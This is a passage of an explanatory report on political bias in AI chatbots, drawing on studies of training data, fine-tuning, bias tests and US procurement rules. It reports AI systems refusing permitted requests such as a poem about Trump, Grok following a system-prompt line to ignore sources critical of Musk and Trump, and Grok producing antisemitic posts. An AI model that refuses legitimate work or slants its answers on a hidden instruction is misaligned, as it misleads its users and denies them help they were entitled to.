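The chatbots leaned left on all four measures. Base models leaned the same way on the first three, but much more mildly, and scored near the centre on the orientation tests. When Rozado combined the measures, every base model scored as less biased than the least biased chatbot. Ranked from least to most biased, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was tenth of the 20 chatbots and GPT-4o was seventeenth.

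Pretraining seems to produce a mild lean that fine-tuning makes larger. Rozado also allows that fine-tuning may be neutral and only make an existing lean easier to measure, since tuned models answer coherently. The phrase test may also be tilted, since RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones, perhaps because phrases like "southern border" are rarer in ordinary English than "health insurance".

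OpenAI does not publish its training text, so Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the text behind three open models and used language models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned either way, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. A separate count, which did not depend on this sorting, also found more articles from left-leaning news outlets than from right-leaning ones.

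Researchers could follow the whole training process for one of the models, OLMo 3. They tested it on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, with 72 variations of each. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished chatbot, for instance towards a larger welfare state and against restrictive migration policy. This is evidence for the training-text explanation that doesn't depend on comparing two different products.

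But the fine-tuning material contained the most lopsided text. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in its example conversations and by 4.5 to 1 in its comparisons between answers. Peterson treated rules and text as separate causes, yet fine-tuning is itself largely training on text, and that text can be slanted even if nobody wrote a rule requiring it.

Ceron and colleagues also report an average correlation of 0.88 between the positions in the training text and those of the models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each correlation rests on just eight policy issues, and the pretraining collections are so similar (0.96 on average) that a model would probably match one it was not trained on. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation does not establish a cause.

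### What happens when the text changes

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether training text can cause a political lean. They continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit, then gave the models the Political Compass test. The models generally moved left after training on left-leaning text and right after training on right-leaning text.

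In the most dramatic case, training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 on the conservative side to 3.03 on the liberal side of the Political Compass, which runs to 10 in each direction. Most of the shifts were small. RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 after Reddit text and 0.64 after news, and extra rounds of training on more partisan text did not push it to the extremes. So the text does affect the lean, but a model already trained on a lot of text is hard to shift with more training. These models are very small by current standards, and the Political Compass is an unreliable measure.

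Peterson charged more specifically that woke academic writing had corrupted the models. Rozado considers a version of this, since academics and journalists lean left on average and some studies find a left-leaning slant in Wikipedia. But judging by open models, he concludes that papers, news and Wikipedia make up only a minor part of the training text. He leaves open where the lean in base models comes from. Universities may influence much other writing, but that is much harder to show.

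Peterson's idea of giving old books more weight has a little support. Feng and colleagues found that BERT models, which learned partly from a collection of books, were more socially conservative than GPT models, which learned more from the web. They suggest the books may be the reason. But the two families differ in many other ways, and the collection consists largely of self-published modern novels rather than old works like Dante's.

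### Is a left lean inevitable?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the lean results from making chatbots safe. AI companies commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Harmlessness in practice means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which reflects the concern for harm and fairness that liberals emphasise. Conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and sanctity, which the companies' guidelines leave out. Honesty means following the evidence, and denying climate change or vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right. Hagendorff concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who call this a problem are in effect arguing against safety.

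The part about harmlessness plausibly explains how a company could produce a lean without meaning to. It also partly supports Peterson, because it implies that the values built into chatbots are politically loaded. But "must" is too strong. Both sides of the abortion dispute say they are preventing harm, and they disagree about who is being harmed. A rule against harassment doesn't settle how many immigrants a country should admit or how high its taxes should be.

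For honesty, Hagendorff relies on an experiment by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), reported in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models on everyday and scientific facts to prefer true statements to false ones, and removed the little political content they found. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements. In 11 of 12 cases the left-wing statements scored higher on average, and the gap was usually bigger in larger models.

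This result doesn't fit Hagendorff's explanation very well. Hagendorff thinks the shift probably comes from accepting the scientific consensus on subjects like climate and public health. But the truth-trained models' strongest leftward tilt by topic was on labour unions, and a model could hardly work out from science questions whether unions are a good thing. Climate change showed no significant tilt beyond the general one, and on the death penalty and taxes the models favoured the right-wing statements. Fulay and colleagues found that superficial features of the wording mostly did not explain the lean, and they left the cause open. GPT-3.5 had written the political statements, which may also have affected the result.

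RightwingGPT shows that fine-tuning can make a model lean right, so a left lean is not inherent in the technology. Hagendorff could still reply that such a model would be less harmless or less honest, which Rozado's four measures did not cover. Some relevant evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who trained their partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation. The two versions trained on right-leaning text were between two and three percentage points less accurate than the original, while the left-leaning versions lost a point or less. However, the models on each side were more lenient towards misinformation from their own side's media, so a left-wing slant reduced honesty too.

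GPT-5.4's two-sided answers are better evidence that a lean is not inevitable. Liberals and conservatives approved of them about equally, and the answers needed no falsehoods or abuse. Hagendorff objects that real neutrality would mean indifference to harm. That may be right about some questions, but school vouchers are not an obvious example.

Hagendorff also attributes the lean to fine-tuning rather than pretraining, but Ceron and colleagues' results for OLMo 3 contradict this. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites research that traces the lean to several sources, including pretraining text, training for truthfulness and model size.

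### Grok

In Rozado's ranking of 20 chatbots, an early version of Musk's Grok was the second least biased, but it still leaned left. Grok should have escaped the lean that Peterson complained of if deliberately added progressive rules were the only cause, so this result counts against that explanation. It doesn't show how much of the lean came from pretraining, because Grok was also fine-tuned.

xAI's own added rules came to light in 2025. A chatbot usually receives a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the company places ahead of the user's question. A company can change these in minutes without retraining anything. In February, users noticed that Grok's included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI's co-founder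 Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and that the company removed it once people pointed it out. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved.

This is the clearest example of what Peterson suspected at OpenAI, a written political instruction added to a finished model. It protected Musk and Trump, and users could find it because xAI left the instructions visible.

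xAI's July 2025 instruction about politically incorrect claims had much worse results, and in the antisemitic posts that followed Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Simon Willison also found Grok looking up Musk's own posts before it answered controversial questions. So added rules can change a chatbot's politics quickly, but one sentence can affect far more than its author intended.

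Willison's finding also points to a cause that Peterson left out, the text a chatbot reads while answering. In October 2026, a study led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races, without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to the Ukrainian news report *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). The researchers used the developer interface. The consumer apps declined to choose, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what ChatGPT's users see. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get the apps to make much the same recommendations.

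Even a slight lean can produce percentages this high, because a model that has to name a party will name the one it leans toward almost every time. When Americans rated Grok's ordinary answers earlier in the year, they found almost no lean.

Grok's choices seem to have depended heavily on its web searches, which drew on conservative sources. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers also found extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some of the requests to Grok, but it is unclear how much these affected its recommendations.

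## What have OpenAI and the US government done about the complaint?

OpenAI responded to the complaints about bias on 16 February 2023, two weeks after the viral post about the Trump and Biden poems. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), it agreed that many of the complaints about biased or offensive answers were valid, and said that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have accepted. The statement names no critic, and it cannot have been a reply to Peterson, who first complained about political bias three months later. It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever answered him by name.

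OpenAI's explanation included both of the causes that Peterson would later propose. It wrote that its models learn some of the biases in their training text, and that the reviewers who rate answers during fine-tuning might introduce others. OpenAI instructed reviewers in written guidelines not to favour any political group, and called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features".

The denial is plausible, but the guidelines could not guarantee neutrality, since even a mild preference among raters can greatly affect a model. OpenAI also published only the part of the guidelines on political and controversial topics, so outsiders could not check the rest.

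*'I can't answer that'* (Kopytoff, 2023) describes the instructions to reviewers in the published part. A section on "culture war" topics listed abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. ChatGPT could write an argument for using more fossil fuels. It was not supposed to argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice, though it could describe the arguments historical people and movements had made. On a subject like racism, it was supposed to report other people's views and not "judge one group as good or bad".

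OpenAI's statement also quotes an instruction to "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". This probably explains the stock reply about having no opinions, which Peterson asked Roemmele about in May. Peterson was right to suspect that somebody had put it there. But the instruction was for ChatGPT to stay out of political disputes, not to take the progressive side. The poems show that a chatbot can still apply a neutral rule unevenly.

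Sam Altman had already said at the start of the month that OpenAI was working on more neutral default settings. In its statement, OpenAI said users would also be able to customise ChatGPT within limits "defined by society", even if it then gave answers that OpenAI strongly disagreed with. The company worried that too much customisation would produce sycophantic chatbots that amplify their users' existing beliefs. It also promised to give reviewers clearer instructions about controversial figures, and said it was working on publishing demographic information about the reviewers.

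### The Model Spec

OpenAI later published the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reports that a February 2025 revision let ChatGPT engage with more controversial topics in the name of "intellectual freedom", and emphasised neutrality and multiple perspectives.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the company was training its models to follow these principles, but that the models people were using "do not yet fully reflect" them. It also lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as a goal, which gives the company a reason to be cautious about politics whatever its staff believe.

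Under the standards that OpenAI drew from the Model Spec for its 2025 bias test, a one-sided answer is acceptable if the user asked for one, and refusing a political request without a valid reason is a form of bias. By these standards, ChatGPT should write the Trump poem, and its mistake in 2023 was refusing to do so.

### OpenAI's own bias test

OpenAI published the test on 9 October 2025 in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. The test had about 500 questions on 100 topics drawn from the US parties' platforms and from cultural disputes over matters like gender roles and parenting. Each topic had five questions, ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. On the border, for example, the angry liberal question asked about "racist border militarization", and the angry conservative one began with the claim that the country "is being invaded". The neutral question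 asked what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning very biased. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes;
- echoing and amplifying the user's political stance;
- expressing political opinions as the model's own;
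- covering one side more than another when the user had not asked for that;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

Of the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, which OpenAI describes as worst-case figures. The two GPT-5 models, instant and thinking, scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The reference answers OpenAI had prepared to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero. The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias on angry ones. Their most common faults were stating opinions, covering one side more and amplifying the user's stance. They rarely refused to answer.

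OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, and estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers showed any sign of political bias. Most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. OpenAI does not say what share of answers are political. The rate could be up to 1% if one answer in a hundred is political, or up to 10% if only one in a thousand is.

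The results seem to conflict with the outside studies in which people judged chatbots' answers and noticed a left-leaning slant. (According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, a small change to the instructions made many of the models that Westwood and colleagues tested more neutral.)

Both kinds of result can be correct, because OpenAI's overall score measures how far answers depart from objectivity and ignores the direction. Here are two invented chatbots, each of which makes a small mistake on every question:

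| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that slightly favour the left | 100 | 50 |
| Answers that slightly favour the right | 0 | 50 |
| Average bias score | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overall lean | Left | None |

The two chatbots get the same score, but a conservative who used chatbot A every day would have good reason to complain. OpenAI did find one sign that the bias had a political direction: angry liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did.

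The choice of grader also matters. OpenAI wrote the standard, and GPT-5 thinking graded answers that included its own. Anthropic, which makes Claude, checked its own bias test by having GPT-5 regrade 250 of the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. People had objected to the same kind of polite non-answer when ChatGPT was asked for the Trump poem. OpenAI's grader may catch these more often, since its instructions listed refusals as a fault.

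OpenAI left web search out of the test, although search results can also bias a chatbot's answers, as they seem to have done with Grok. The scores are for models that OpenAI has since replaced.

### The order on "woke AI"

The complaint had already become federal policy when OpenAI published its test. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order does not mention Peterson, and there is no evidence that he influenced it.

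The order gives three examples of the problem. One AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order does not name the models. Two of the examples involve pictures, but the order's rules directly cover only models that answer in words.

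Federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Contracts must include these principles. If a vendor breaks them and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system.

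The neutrality principle is narrower than the order's title suggests. Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments in a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Political bias that a model picks up unintentionally from its training text, or from raters trying to be fair, would not obviously break this rule. The exception for judgments that users can see is also broad. It might have covered xAI's 2025 instruction telling Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, because users could read it, though the instruction would have been more likely to violate the truth-seeking principle.

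### How the rules stand now

Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted in October that it was still unclear how companies could comply with the order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued detailed guidance on 11 December 2025. The guidance, OMB director Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

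At minimum, a vendor must supply its acceptable-use policy, a summary document about the model or system, help materials, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt, details of the content filters, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The guidance repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". It does not apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

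The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then wrote its own contract clause. According to the law firm WSGR, an earlier draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to keep their AI systems consistent with both principles, and it still mentioned diversity, equity and inclusion. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to a later draft, and that the principles were among the disputed points.

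GSA largely conceded on the wording. The final version mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They have seven days to report a material change that makes the model's answers more biased.

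But the government kept the right to run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". It can also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

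The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a departure from its existing regulations. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says formal rulemaking will follow.

The Pentagon kept more of the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that gives Pentagon buyers templates for writing the "Unbiased AI Principles" into contracts. Buyers can adapt the templates, but compliance with the White House directives is mandatory.

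### Vance's speech at Samford University

Vice President JD Vance extended the complaint beyond federal purchasing in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026, presenting political bias in AI as a threat to free speech (Zimmermann, 2026, *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*). He said that the creators of almost every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", were extremely secular and extremely progressive, and that without accountability "they will embed their worldview into every search, every chat, and every response" (Webindia123, 2026, *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*).

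His example was that Claude had recently rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, which compares news coverage of the speech, found no further detail in the reports. The story is hard to judge without knowing what the homeowner asked for or what reason Claude gave. Even if it is accurate, it is a single anecdote and has the same weakness as the 2023 screenshots.

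The exception for Musk is also odd. Molloy (2026) replied in *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias* that Musk is "the one guy who's been caught doing it". That fairly describes Grok's record, though xAI denied that Musk was behind the instruction that protected him.

Vance told the audience that a robot was trying to take away their right to free speech. A chatbot that filters its answers does not stop anyone from speaking, and the First Amendment limits the government, not private companies. His worry about information is stronger, because if people rely on a few chatbots for most of what they know, a slant shared by all of them could matter a great deal even if nobody bans anything.

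He wanted Congress to pass free-speech protections for the age of AI. Otherwise, he said, the next Democratic president would preside over "the worst censorship problem in 250 years of American history". Such protections could go much further than Trump's order, which says the government should be hesitant to regulate how private companies' models work.

### Could a neutrality test be slanted?

The order shows how a government test of neutrality could impose a slant. DEI is the only "dogma" it names, and its definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. A federal analyst might ask a chatbot whether employers discriminate by race. An accurate answer would mention experiments in which researchers sent employers near-identical CVs under different names, and it might say that some researchers attribute the results to unconscious bias. It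 is unclear whether that answer would count as truth-seeking or as dogma under the order. A vendor that wanted to keep its contract might train the model to avoid the subject, and the government would then have caused the kind of refusal that conservatives complained about in 2023.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

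Defenders of the order can reasonably reply that it covers only what the government buys, and that a buyer is entitled to ask for a neutral product. The order also tells OMB to avoid being too prescriptive and to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or tests. OMB has since dropped the reference to DEI, and GSA has dropped most of the language about ideology. However, GSA's new phrase, "unsolicited ideological content", is vague, which gives officials more freedom to punish answers they dislike.

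Hickok (2026) makes nearly the opposite objection in Lawfare, that OMB's guidance is too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts. An agency that asked OpenAI for evidence of neutrality could receive the October 2025 test, which OpenAI designed and graded with its own model. The government's right to run its own tests under the GSA clause would help, but it increases the risk of an official slant. Published questions and human judges from both parties, as in the study by Stray and colleagues, would reduce both problems, though someone would still have to choose the questions.

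Republicans have their own reason to want such safeguards. If the clause stays in force, the next Democratic president, whom Vance warned about, will inherit the power to decide what counts as ideological content.
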